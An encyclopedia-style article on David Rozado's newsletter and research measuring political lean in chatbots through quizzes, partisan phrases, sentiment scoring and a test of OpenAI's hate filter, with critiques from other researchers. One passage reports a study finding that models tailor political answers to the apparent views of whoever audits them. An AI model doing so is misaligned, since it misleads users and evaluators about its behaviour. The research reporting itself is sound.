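# Rozado's Visual Analytics: David Rozado's measurements of political bias in language models

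## The newsletter, its author and the models it tests

*Rozado's Visual Analytics* is a Substack newsletter by David Rozado, a computer scientist in New Zealand. Since December 2022 he has used it mainly to report how large language models answer political questions. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on one. Rozado gives these models political quizzes, analyses their open-ended writing, and sets them controlled tasks. On most of the quizzes, nearly all of the models score left of centre.

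The newsletter's tagline is "Underexplored Research Topics", and it covers more than language models. Rozado has also written about Wikipedia's neutrality, how often academic papers use words for prejudice, and AI flattery, which is chatbots' tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. Reletter's June 2026 directory entry, *Rozado’s Visual Analytics*, lists 46 issues in about five years. The newest issue it lists is the flattery essay, which Rozado posted on 5 August 2025 after first publishing it at an outlet called Free The Inquiry.

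Rozado has meanwhile continued the research elsewhere. His project with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his studies of expert forecasting, won a 2025 ACX Grant. Manifund's *David Rozado*, his profile on a site that funds charitable projects, lists $50,000 for the project. In an update from about May 2026 on the project page, Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, Rozado reports that a paper is finished and under submission to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The paper examines whether a model keeps to the same standard of evidence when only the political cues in a case change.

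### The author

Rozado received his doctorate in computer science from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2011, according to the University of Buckingham's *Mr David Rozado*. Buckingham, in England, has made him an honorary research fellow. His early papers, several of which the Accessibility Software Hub lists, deal with controlling a computer by gaze and facial gestures, and with software for people with motor impairments. A March press release from the Manhattan Institute, *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), lists him as an associate professor at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, the national body that had absorbed the country's polytechnics. A year later, in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) listed himself as an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in Dunedin.

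Rozado came to the subject through a 2020 paper in *PLOS ONE* on word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes it from the contexts in which the word occurs, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. If the numbers for one group's names are more similar to those for unpleasant words than another group's are, the embeddings reflect an association in the training text. Rozado used large sentiment lexicons (lists of words marked as positive or negative) to screen embeddings for many such associations at once, and concluded that researchers were underreporting some types of bias. In *Q+A*, an interview for the website Campus Reform, Kearns asked Rozado how his interest in ChatGPT began. He said this earlier work had shown him how little academic literature there was on political bias in machine learning, and that testing ChatGPT was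 "an obvious next step".

He had also spent several years measuring sentiment in news headlines and counting prejudice-related words in the press. His later studies of chatbot text reuse many of those methods.

Rozado thinks chatbots should not take sides on normative questions, meaning questions about what ought to be, which evidence alone cannot settle. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) accepts that a chatbot should say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the scientific evidence supports it, but not that it should take sides on the death penalty or immigration quotas. He objects most to a chatbot that takes sides while professing neutrality, as ChatGPT often did. His scores do not depend on this standard, so a reader can reject it and still accept his measurements, though the word "bias" in his titles partly assumes it.

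### From post to paper

Rozado's main posts on AI are these:

- 5 or 6 December 2022: four political quizzes given to ChatGPT, within a week of its release
- 24 December 2022: a retest
- January 2023: fifteen quizzes given to the ChatGPT version of 9 January
- February 2023: RightWingGPT, a model that Rozado trained to give right-leaning answers
- 2 February 2024: *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, a comparison of many companies' models
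- 26 February 2024: the "Woke Test" of the quiz site IDRlabs, given to several models
- 28 October 2024: AI political preferences from a European perspective
- 23 January 2025: *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which combines four methods
- 28 January 2025: OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer
- 29 January 2025: models from the Chinese company DeepSeek
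- 22 April 2025: newer models on four quizzes
- 19 May 2025: how models choose between job candidates
- 5 August 2025: AI flattery

(The date of the earliest post is slightly uncertain: UnHerd (2022) has 5 December and The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* has 6 December. For RightWingGPT the month comes from Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), an economics blog that quoted the post.)

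The larger studies tend to start as quick posts and appear later in more formal outlets. The ChatGPT tests did so in little more than three months. On 13 December 2022 the libertarian magazine Reason published a popular version, *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (Rozado, 2022). The Christmas Eve retest then seemed to show ChatGPT moving towards the centre, and Rozado suspected that OpenAI had intervened. In his January tests it was back on the left, and he now described both December analyses as preliminary and short of data, The Decoder reports. The January results became *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), a paper in the MDPI journal Social Sciences. They appeared again in *Danger in the Machine*, which the Manhattan Institute published on 14 March 2023 together with the RightWingGPT experiment and a study of OpenAI's content filter.

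A post, a journal paper and a policy brief can all use the same set of answers from one version of one chatbot, so they may not count as separate pieces of evidence.

The 2024 study was published almost as quickly. Rozado ran the tests in December 2023 and January 2024, posted the results on 2 February, and released a preprint (a manuscript made public before a journal accepts it) the same month. PLOS ONE, a journal of the nonprofit Public Library of Science, published the paper that July. The four-method study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), came out in a different order. The Manhattan Institute released it on the same day that the newsletter ran a shorter account, part of which is only for paying subscribers, and the preprint followed in March.

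The Manhattan Institute is a conservative think tank in New York. It describes itself in Rozado's report as committed to "economic opportunity, individual liberty, and the rule of law". In a 2023 press release on the findings, it warned that the Biden administration's equity efforts could further embed such biases in federal agencies' AI systems. A think tank has an interest in which results it promotes, and its reports do not go through a journal's peer review. But Rozado put the complete ChatGPT dialogues from the early tests in an open repository, so sceptics can check the answers without trusting the publisher.

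### How a developer makes a conversational model

Rozado groups the models he tests by stage of training, and much of the argument about where a political lean originates depends on these stages.

Training begins with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a collection of raw web documents. The text arrives as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the network assigned to it given all the preceding tokens. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model.

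A base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. This makes base models hard to use, and companies rarely offer them to the public.

The developer turns the base model into a conversational one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Human contractors write many of these examples, each showing a request and a good reply. Most developers then add a round of feedback, in which the model produces several replies to the same request and people or another AI system judge which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer typically trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the conversational model until its replies score well. A newer technique, direct preference optimization, trains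 the conversational model directly on the comparisons, without a second model.

### Where a lean could enter

In the Reason article, Rozado thought the pretraining text was the most likely source of the models' political bias. News outlets, universities and social media platforms supply much of the influential writing on the internet, and surveys he cites find that most professionals in those institutions lean left. If their politics influence what they write, a model that learns to predict their writing will pick up the same lean. The surveys cover only the professionals' politics, and Rozado claimed only that these could conceivably influence their writing.

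The same article reports a different suggestion from the AI researcher Álvaro Barbero Jiménez, that the people who rated ChatGPT's replies may not have been representative of society and may have unintentionally rewarded their own views. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado adds that the raters' instructions could have been biased, as could OpenAI's choices in designing the model and its filters.

By 2024 Rozado was testing models from many companies and finding much the same lean in all of them, so he needed an explanation that did not depend on one firm's raters. He offers two. The first is that developers often fine-tune new models on text produced by ChatGPT, which could spread ChatGPT's lean, though he doubts that every model in his sample had learned from ChatGPT, or had learned enough from it to determine its politics. The second is that models may generalize from norms that don't seem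 political. Contractors at different companies may share a culture that shapes the examples they write, and examples that teach a model to be considerate towards disadvantaged groups, for instance, might also shift its answers about welfare spending. This could happen without anyone intending it, and Rozado says explicitly that his results are not evidence that companies put political preferences into their models on purpose.

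One way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training is to test base models alongside conversational ones. When Rozado did this with quizzes, the base models scored close to the centre. He calls the result inconclusive about pretraining, which seems right, because base models often reply incoherently and a program that picks its answers at random also scores near the centre. Pretraining may also create a lean that becomes visible only once fine-tuning has taught the model to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. In 2025 Rozado examined what base models write as well as how they answer quizzes, and found a mild left lean in their writing. The pretraining text may therefore contribute to the lean, and something later in training probably amplifies it.

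Rozado made RightWingGPT by fine-tuning an OpenAI model to move it to the right, for less than $300 in computing costs, which shows that fine-tuning can produce a political lean. Whether it did so in ChatGPT depends on what OpenAI's training data contained, and Rozado told Kearns that no one outside the company could know that. He wanted independent experts to have access to the data and the filters.

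### What a political orientation test is

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that uses answers to political questions to place the respondent on a scale or match them with an ideology or party. Most of the tests Rozado uses are free online quizzes for people curious about their own politics. For the 2024 study, he chose tests mainly by their rank in Google's search results and added two with an academic background.

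The Political Compass Test is a typical example. In one item, the test-taker judges whether the old socialist maxim "From each according to his ability, to each according to his need" is fundamentally a good idea. According to National Review, the allowed answers are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no option for "it depends". People who take the quiz accept this limit, but a chatbot will often discuss the maxim instead of choosing an answer. The tester then has to make it pick one of the four, which is called a forced choice.

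The answers determine a point on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from economic left to right, so agreeing with the maxim moves the point left. The vertical axis is social and runs from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top. Both run from −10 to 10, with zero as neutral. The social axis separates people whom a single left–right line would group together, such as two supporters of high taxes who disagree about whether the state should ban drugs. People who want the state to control both the economy and private life fall in the upper-left corner, and minarchists, who want hardly any state, fall in the lower-right.

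Another test, on the quiz site iSideWith, reports how much the taker agrees with each political party. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz assigns the taker to a named group, and in December 2022 it placed ChatGPT in "Establishment Liberals".

The makers of a quiz set its zero point when they choose the items and the weight of each answer. "Left of centre" therefore means left of that quiz's centre, which may not match where the voters of any country stand. Rozado concedes that every such test has its own calibration biases, so he uses several and checks whether they agree. A score near the centre is harder to interpret than one far from it, because it can come from moderate views on everything or from strong left-wing and right-wing views that cancel out.

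## Political quizzes given to chatbots

### ChatGPT, December 2022 to January 2023

Rozado gave ChatGPT its first four quizzes on 5 and 6 December 2022. All four placed it left of centre, as he wrote in Reason. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's answers on the Political Compass Test were against the death penalty and free markets, and in favour of abortion, higher taxes on the rich and benefits for people who refuse to work.

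About two weeks later he repeated the quizzes on a newer version, dated 15 December. He reported in his newsletter that three of the four results had moved towards the centre. *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, published in a journal the following March, says that only two did and calls the change mild. Four quizzes are too few to distinguish an intervention by OpenAI from ordinary variation between runs, and Rozado could not automate hundreds of repeats because ChatGPT had no public API.

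In January Rozado enlarged the set to fifteen quizzes, one of them in Spanish, and often added "please choose one of the following" before the list of answers. He gave fourteen of the quizzes to the 9 January version of ChatGPT. That version refused to answer some questions in Pew's Political Typology Quiz, so for Pew he used answers from the 15 December version. Fourteen of the fifteen quizzes rated ChatGPT as left-leaning, and the Nolan Test rated it as centrist. Rozado now said with more confidence that ChatGPT preferred left-leaning answers, and he treated the shift in December as an oscillation.

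The agreement among fourteen of the fifteen quizzes is weaker than it sounds, because six of the fifteen come from one website, IDRlabs, and one of those six appears to be the Spanish edition of another. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that IDRlabs also offers a test of which Greek god the taker most resembles.

Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023), in *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, reran several of the same quizzes and found a weaker lean to the left. ChatGPT scored 2.8% to the right on one IDRlabs test, which is close to neutral, and was neutral on three of the four scales of another. It still scored 30% to the left on the Political Compass Test, the quiz later researchers have used most. The size of the lean therefore depends a good deal on the quiz and perhaps on the version of ChatGPT.

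### One question in the 2024 study

By December 2023 Rozado could automate giving the quizzes. For the study that became the PLOS ONE paper, he gave 11 quizzes to 24 conversational models. One item, from the Political Compass, is the proposition "the freer the market, the freer the people".

For each test item, a script draws an opening and a closing phrase at random from two lists, one of 18 phrases and one of 28. In an example from Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a later test that copied Rozado's wording, the opening begins "Give me a sense of your preferences regarding the following question/statement" and includes an instruction to choose from a list. The proposition and its four allowed answers follow, and the closing phrase is "make sure you answer with one of the options above". Because the phrases vary between items, no single wording can bias every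 answer in the same direction. The script sends each prompt in an empty chat, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones.

The reply might be one word or a paragraph. The script passes it to GPT-3.5, which classifies it as one of the four allowed answers, a step called stance detection. To check this step, Rozado rated 119 replies himself, and his ratings matched GPT-3.5's on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91 out of a possible 1.

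If a reply is a refusal or matches none of the quiz's answers, the script treats it as invalid and repeats the question, up to ten times, before leaving the item blank. Three of the quizzes don't accept blanks, so the script picks an answer at random on those, which it did for only 105 of 96,240 items. Each of the 24 models took each of the 11 quizzes ten times, for a total of 2,640 administrations, and Rozado averaged the ten scores.

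On average, 11% of a model's replies were invalid. The rate was below 1% for one version of Gemini and 33% for GPT-4, which often said it had no political preferences. Retrying turns most of these refusals into answers. If a model refused at random a third of the time, it would refuse ten times in a row on only about one item in 60,000. So a model that often declines to take a side can get the same score as one that never declines.

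### Twenty-four models and a zero

On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to 10, the 24 models averaged −3.69, with a standard deviation of 1.74. To judge whether such an average could be an accident, Rozado used a t-test, which divides the average by its standard error:

t = −3.69 / (1.74 / √24) ≈ −10.4

The average is more than ten standard errors below zero. If the models were independent draws from a population centred on zero, a result this extreme would occur less than once in a billion samples. On the social axis, the models averaged −4.19, towards the libertarian end.

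The models are not independent of one another, though. Some come from the same company, at least one is a modified version of another developer's model, and most learned from overlapping collections of web text. Some may also have learned from ChatGPT's output. If the 24 models carried only as much independent information as six, a number chosen purely for illustration, t would be about −5.2. That is still far enough from zero to support a left lean in the sample, but not the one-in-a-billion figure. The models' agreement also does not amount to 24 separate confirmations of any one cause.

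The zero point is a harder problem because it is where random answers land, and the t-test cannot show whether the centre of any electorate is there too. The Nolan Test again rated most of the models as moderates. Rozado calls the test a substantial outlier but does not explain why its results differ.

Quizzes that match the taker with parties do not need a zero point. On the American edition of iSideWith, the models agreed more with the Democrats and Greens than with the Republicans and Libertarians. On the British edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists. These results depend on how well iSideWith has recorded the parties' positions, but they are better evidence than distance from zero of how the models lean relative to real politics.

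### Does forced choice create the lean?

Röttger and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten models. Their first prompts listed the four options but did not tell the model to pick one. Four of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which gave only one valid answer across 248 prompts in total. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave a valid answer about three-quarters of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. The model argued both sides in 63 of them, argued one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. They conclude that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when forced is poor evidence of its values.

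Prompt wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions and −3.2 when told to "state" its opinion. Across ten near-identical wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than the quiz's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

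Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. The title *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* suggests that the result is arbitrary, but this consistency supports Rozado's reply that results point in a similar direction across retakes, models and tests. He also reports that scores varied little when a model retook a quiz, with a standard deviation that was typically 8% of the mean.

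The two sets of results are compatible. Rozado draws new phrases for every item, so the effects of wording largely cancel out within a run. Röttger and colleagues kept one wording for all 62 propositions, so its effect accumulated. The low variation in Rozado's results shows that his averages are repeatable, but the answer to any one question may still depend heavily on how he asks it.

Rozado calls the worry about forced choice "more valid". His best evidence on it comes from a second set of runs, in which he removed the closing phrase, made the models' output less random and allowed longer replies. The average rate of invalid responses rose from 11% to 20%, but the conversational models' scores hardly changed, so the closing phrase probably did not create the lean. These runs were still not an unforced test, because the prompt kept the list of allowed answers, and an opening like the one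 Brookings copied already asks for a choice.

Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral express an opinion on each proposition in free text, such as a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. The usual answer changed from agreement to disagreement on about a third of the propositions and never changed the other way. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions were from left to right. Since every change was towards disagreement, the shift may reflect a tendency to disagree in longer texts as much as different politics.

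A habit of disagreeing would also distort the quiz results. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) classes 36 of the 62 propositions as right-leaning and 20 as left-leaning, so a model that disagreed with everything would give more left-wing answers than right-wing ones. Rozado's comparison with random answers cannot rule this out, because a random program agrees as often as it disagrees. Röttger and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Hartmann and colleagues negated the propositions. GPT-3.5 stayed in the left-libertarian quarter but moved substantially closer to the centre. Some of the distance from the centre on this quiz probably comes from how the items are phrased. Rozado also used other quizzes, which partly guards against this.

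In Normal Tech's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a harsher critique of a different study, *More human than human* by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023). That study compared a model's own answers with those it gave when impersonating people on either side of politics. Narayanan and Kapoor object that it tested an older model than the one in ChatGPT, put dozens of questions into one prompt, and relied on the model to say how a Democrat would answer. None of these faults applies to Rozado's 2024 study, which tested the models it named, sent each question separately and used the quizzes' own scoring.

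Their point about forced choice does apply to Rozado. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of the 62 propositions when they asked for one, but answered directly about 80% of the time when they made it pick an option. They think the bias that matters most is the kind that appears in ordinary conversations, and Rozado has come close to agreeing. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, he writes that forced choice does not reflect how people typically use these systems, and that bias is likely to show in subtler ways in long, open-ended text.

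### Newer models and more refusals

Rozado kept using the quizzes for quick updates. In late January 2025 he compared OpenAI's o1 models with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and a day later he reported that DeepSeek's models had political preferences similar to those of American models. The cause of the lean is therefore not confined to American companies, though shared web text and training on ChatGPT's output could both explain the resemblance. In April Rozado gave four quizzes to the latest models and again found them left of centre. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was nearest the centre on average across the four.

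According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds*, another team, from Peking University and Renmin University, gave the Political Compass Test to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newer versions had shifted right but remained on the left overall.

Later in 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and Pew's quiz. Its researchers asked each question three times in new chats and repeated the closing instruction up to five times if a chatbot refused. The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, though Grok was a partial exception. It had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since Rozado's 2024 study, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal", the same group as ChatGPT in December 2022.

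Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab built to be conservative, scored in Pew's most right-wing group. The quizzes can evidently detect a right lean, as they also did with a model that Rozado had fine-tuned to have one. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, scored on the left in both quizzes.

Two of the mainstream chatbots largely refused to take part. Gemini kept replying that it had no political beliefs, although the version Rozado tested through Google's developer interface two years earlier had answered almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the model it replaced, and sometimes said it was choosing an option arbitrarily because the tester insisted. A score built from such answers may mean nothing, and it leaves out the refusal, which is what a user who asked the question would see.

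### Opposite views behind one average

Grok's results also show that a score near the centre does not always mean moderate answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven leaned left. Grok averaged −7.8, close to the centre, but its answers varied widely between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.8 compared with 8.1 for GPT. Role-play differs from a quiz, though, and Grok 3's central position in Rozado's update may have a different explanation.

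Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across 43 models. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills that had come before Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a large election survey. This let them place each model among real legislators, judges and voters, without relying on where a quiz sets its center. Most models looked moderate overall, but only because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. A model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

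These models, too, had to choose from fixed answers, usually while playing a role such as a member of the House of Representatives. The main conclusions held when the researchers dropped the roles. The researchers also avoid the term "political bias" because, they say, nobody has a good definition of political neutrality. Rozado acknowledges that a central score can conceal opposing views. A score like −3.69 can conceal them too, since it gives only the balance of a model's answers and doesn't show which issues produced it.

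### Quiz results from 2026

The left lean on the Political Compass Test has persisted under stricter controls. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used 300 combinations of prompt settings, in a design that places a model near zero if it chooses answers by format rather than content. The larger conversational models still landed mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant. According to the paper, a model near the centre may be responding too weakly to the propositions to show any preference.

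*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* argues that models adjust their answers to suit whoever appears to be testing them. Its researchers put 587 questions to six models, with and without an introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". Rozado's opening and closing phrases are politically neutral, so varying them cannot reveal this adjustment. If a quiz question alone already suggests a left-leaning researcher, the adjustment would affect all of his scores.

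The most direct check on what a quiz score predicts comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on specific laws several times a year. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The models leaned left, but when he had them vote on real referendums, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP, and less with the Social Democrats and Greens.

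Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums. They rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias against change more than a left or right position. Some models also answered differently depending on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 was consistent across languages 98% of the time, but a Mistral model only 50%. A left-leaning questionnaire score was therefore a poor predictor of how these models would vote on an actual law.

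## Analyses of free text and controlled experiments

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado's main study of open-ended replies, covers 20 conversational models, six base models and two models he had trained to be partisan.

He had each model write about 5,000 texts: 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges and journalists. One of the prompts was "Tell me the most important facts to know about", followed by a name. He derived three scores from these texts and a fourth from three quizzes.

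### Phrases from Congress

The first score adapts a 2010 study of American newspapers, which found that left-leaning papers favoured phrases common among Democrats in Congress and right-leaning papers favoured those common among Republicans. A partisan bigram is a two-word phrase that one party uses much more than the other. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are Democratic bigrams, and "southern border" and "balanced budget" are Republican ones.

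To find the bigrams (two-word phrases) most typical of each party, Rozado took remarks in the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022 and computed a chi-squared statistic for every bigram. The statistic is large when the two parties' rates of use differ by much more than chance would explain. He dropped bigrams that the New York Times rarely prints, since many of those are congressional jargon, and kept the 1,000 most partisan for each party.

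He then compared how often a model used each of these phrases with how often each party did. His measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they have nothing in common. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Suppose there were only two phrases, "gun violence" and "southern border", and a model used them in the proportion 70 to 30. Democrats use them 80 to 20, and Republicans 20 to 80. The average of the model and the Democrats is 75 to 25, so the divergence between them is

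½ [0.7 log₂(0.7/0.75) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.25)] + ½ [0.8 log₂(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25)] ≈ 0.01

The same calculation for the model and the Republicans gives about 0.19. Rozado subtracts the Republican figure from the Democratic one, which here gives −0.18. A negative score means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

All 20 conversational models had negative scores. The base models did too, but their scores were much closer to zero. Of the two partisan models, LeftWingGPT strongly favoured Democratic phrases, while RightWingGPT only slightly favoured Republican ones.

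RightWingGPT's weak score suggests that the zero point may be misplaced. Rozado says that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. People who never discuss politics still mention "health insurance", but few mention a "balanced budget". If so, a neutral text would score as Democratic. The prompts may add to the problem, because "voting rights" is both a Democratic bigram and one of the topics he asked about.

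Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated strongly (r = 0.80) with the ratings of AllSides, which classifies outlets from left to right. This suggests that the method can put texts in roughly the right political order, but it may still misplace the centre, because a correlation does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. The base models provide better evidence about the centre. They imitate ordinary web text and answered the same prompts, but scored closer to zero than the conversational models. Common English is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lean, although incoherent base-model text could also have pulled their scores towards zero.

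The method is less reliable on short texts. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) used congressional phrases to score Reddit comments, and the scores correlated only modestly with seven other measures of slant. A single comment may contain few or none of the phrases. Rozado pools thousands of texts per model, which should reduce this problem.

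### Recommendations, leaders and parties

For the second score, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it labelled the sentiment of each text about a public figure as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The conversational models' recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and their texts were generally more positive about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones.

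Rozado had already used both methods in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, a newsletter post of October 2024 on 24 models. He collected 14,400 policy recommendations for the European Union and did the same for the United Kingdom. In both cases the labeller classed more than 80% of the recommendations as left-leaning. On housing, most conversational models emphasised "social housing" and "rent control", whereas RightWingGPT emphasised supply and new construction. On civil rights, the conversational models' most frequent terms included "hate speech" but not "free speech".

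The sentiment results varied with the subject. National leaders of the left averaged +0.48 and those of the right +0.36, with no consistent pattern across countries. The differences were larger for parties and ideologies:

| Subject of the text | Conversational models, left | Conversational models, right | Base models, left | Base models, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | +0.71 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
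| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Political extremes | +0.06 | −0.77 | −0.18 | −0.46 |

Texts about leaders may show a smaller gap because they consist mostly of biographical facts. Facts can also produce a gap without any political preference, since an accurate account of a politician who resigned in disgrace will sound negative. The last row is harder to explain this way, because Rozado changed only "left" to "right" in the prompts. But the press that the models learned from may not use "far right" and "far left" as equivalent terms.

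Another reader objection, made in the comments under Rozado's post, was that people on the left write more advice to governments, while libertarians write little that begins "We recommend that EU leaders do X". If so, a request for policy recommendations would draw on left-leaning documents, whatever the model's general politics. This could account for part of the 80%, but it does not explain the sentiment scores.

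The labeller is another weak point, because it is also a language model and may share the lean it is supposed to detect. The results understate the lean if GPT-4o-mini treats moderately left-wing proposals as centrist, and overstate it if GPT-4o-mini is too quick to call regulation left-wing. It labelled the texts of Rozado's two partisan models mostly as he intended, but those are easy cases and are weak evidence of how well it distinguishes centrist texts from mildly left-leaning ones.

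### A ranking and its rivals

To combine the four scores, Rozado converted each to a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score, μ is the average for that method and σ is the standard deviation. He then averaged each model's four z-scores. Gemma 1.1 2b, a small open Google model, ranked as the least biased conversational model, followed by Grok. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked as the most biased, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as the fourth most biased.

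A z-score measures a model's distance from the average of the models, so the ranking is relative. If every model moved equally far to the left, the ranking would not change. The claim that even the best-placed models lean left comes from the separate results of each method. Averaging also gives the four methods equal weight, although three of them use the same texts and two of those use the same labeller. Rozado says he does not know what ranking a different mix of methods would produce.

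Model size may also affect the ranking. Four of the five least biased models have seven billion parameters or fewer. Weaker models may write less coherently, which would bring their scores closer to zero. Gemma 1.1 7b, which ranks sixteenth, is an exception.

Human readers produced a very different order. In a study described in Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Readers rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by xAI's. They rated Google's the least slanted, with an average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The researchers' own account, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant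 dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), reports 180,126 evaluations. This method doesn't need a quiz or an AI labeller, but it measures what readers perceive, and Hall acknowledges that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral to them.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, give a third order of the models. They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was. Among the American models, Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive values and Grok the least. That matches Rozado's order for those two, but Buyl and colleagues found OpenAI's model similar to Grok, while Rozado placed it near Gemini.

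Different model versions may explain some of these disagreements, but the evidence for a general left lean is still much better than the evidence for any ranking of companies. Rozado's free-text scores and the American readers' judgments both indicate a left lean. In a smaller study with a similar result, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) asked ChatGPT eight questions from accounts with different apparent politics. Its replies to a user it knew nothing about most resembled those to a user with Democratic views.

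Buyl and colleagues reject the idea of a neutral baseline, and their scores only compare models with one another, so they do not address the direction of bias. Their main addition is the effect of country. American models prompted in English were more favourable towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese. Rozado's quizzes had found DeepSeek's politics similar to those of American models, but quizzes about taxes and abortion would miss this kind of difference. The journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published the study. Tijl De Bie, one of its researchers, told Dolan (2026) in an interview for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter given how widely people will use these models.

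### OpenAI's content filter

In January 2023 Rozado ran a controlled experiment on the filter that OpenAI used to detect hateful text. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each demographic group. The insults were the same for every group, so any difference in the filter's average score came from the group's name.

The filter gave higher hate scores to insults about women than to the same insults about men. It also scored insults about liberals higher than those about conservatives, and insults about Democrats higher than those about Republicans. The p-values are about 10⁻²³⁹ for gender and 10⁻¹⁴¹ for party. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the filter treated the groups alike. With thousands of sentences per group, even a modest difference produces a tiny p-value.

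The effect size is more informative. Rozado reports eta squared, the share of the total variation in scores that the choice of group explains. It was 0.078 for gender, 0.066 for ideology and 0.024 for party, so the party label explained about 2% of the variation. These figures may understate the disparity because the total variation includes the difference between mild and vicious insults, even though each group received the same mixture. Comparing each sentence with its exact counterpart would probably give a larger effect.

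Rozado interprets the results to mean that the filter tends to protect groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. He notes exceptions, since the filter gave little protection to old, poor or less educated people but did protect Democrats, whom few would call disadvantaged. The pattern could also have arisen because the filter's training examples contained more abuse of some groups than of others. The experiment tested a separate filter, so it is weak evidence about the politics of ChatGPT's own replies.

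### Choosing between job candidates

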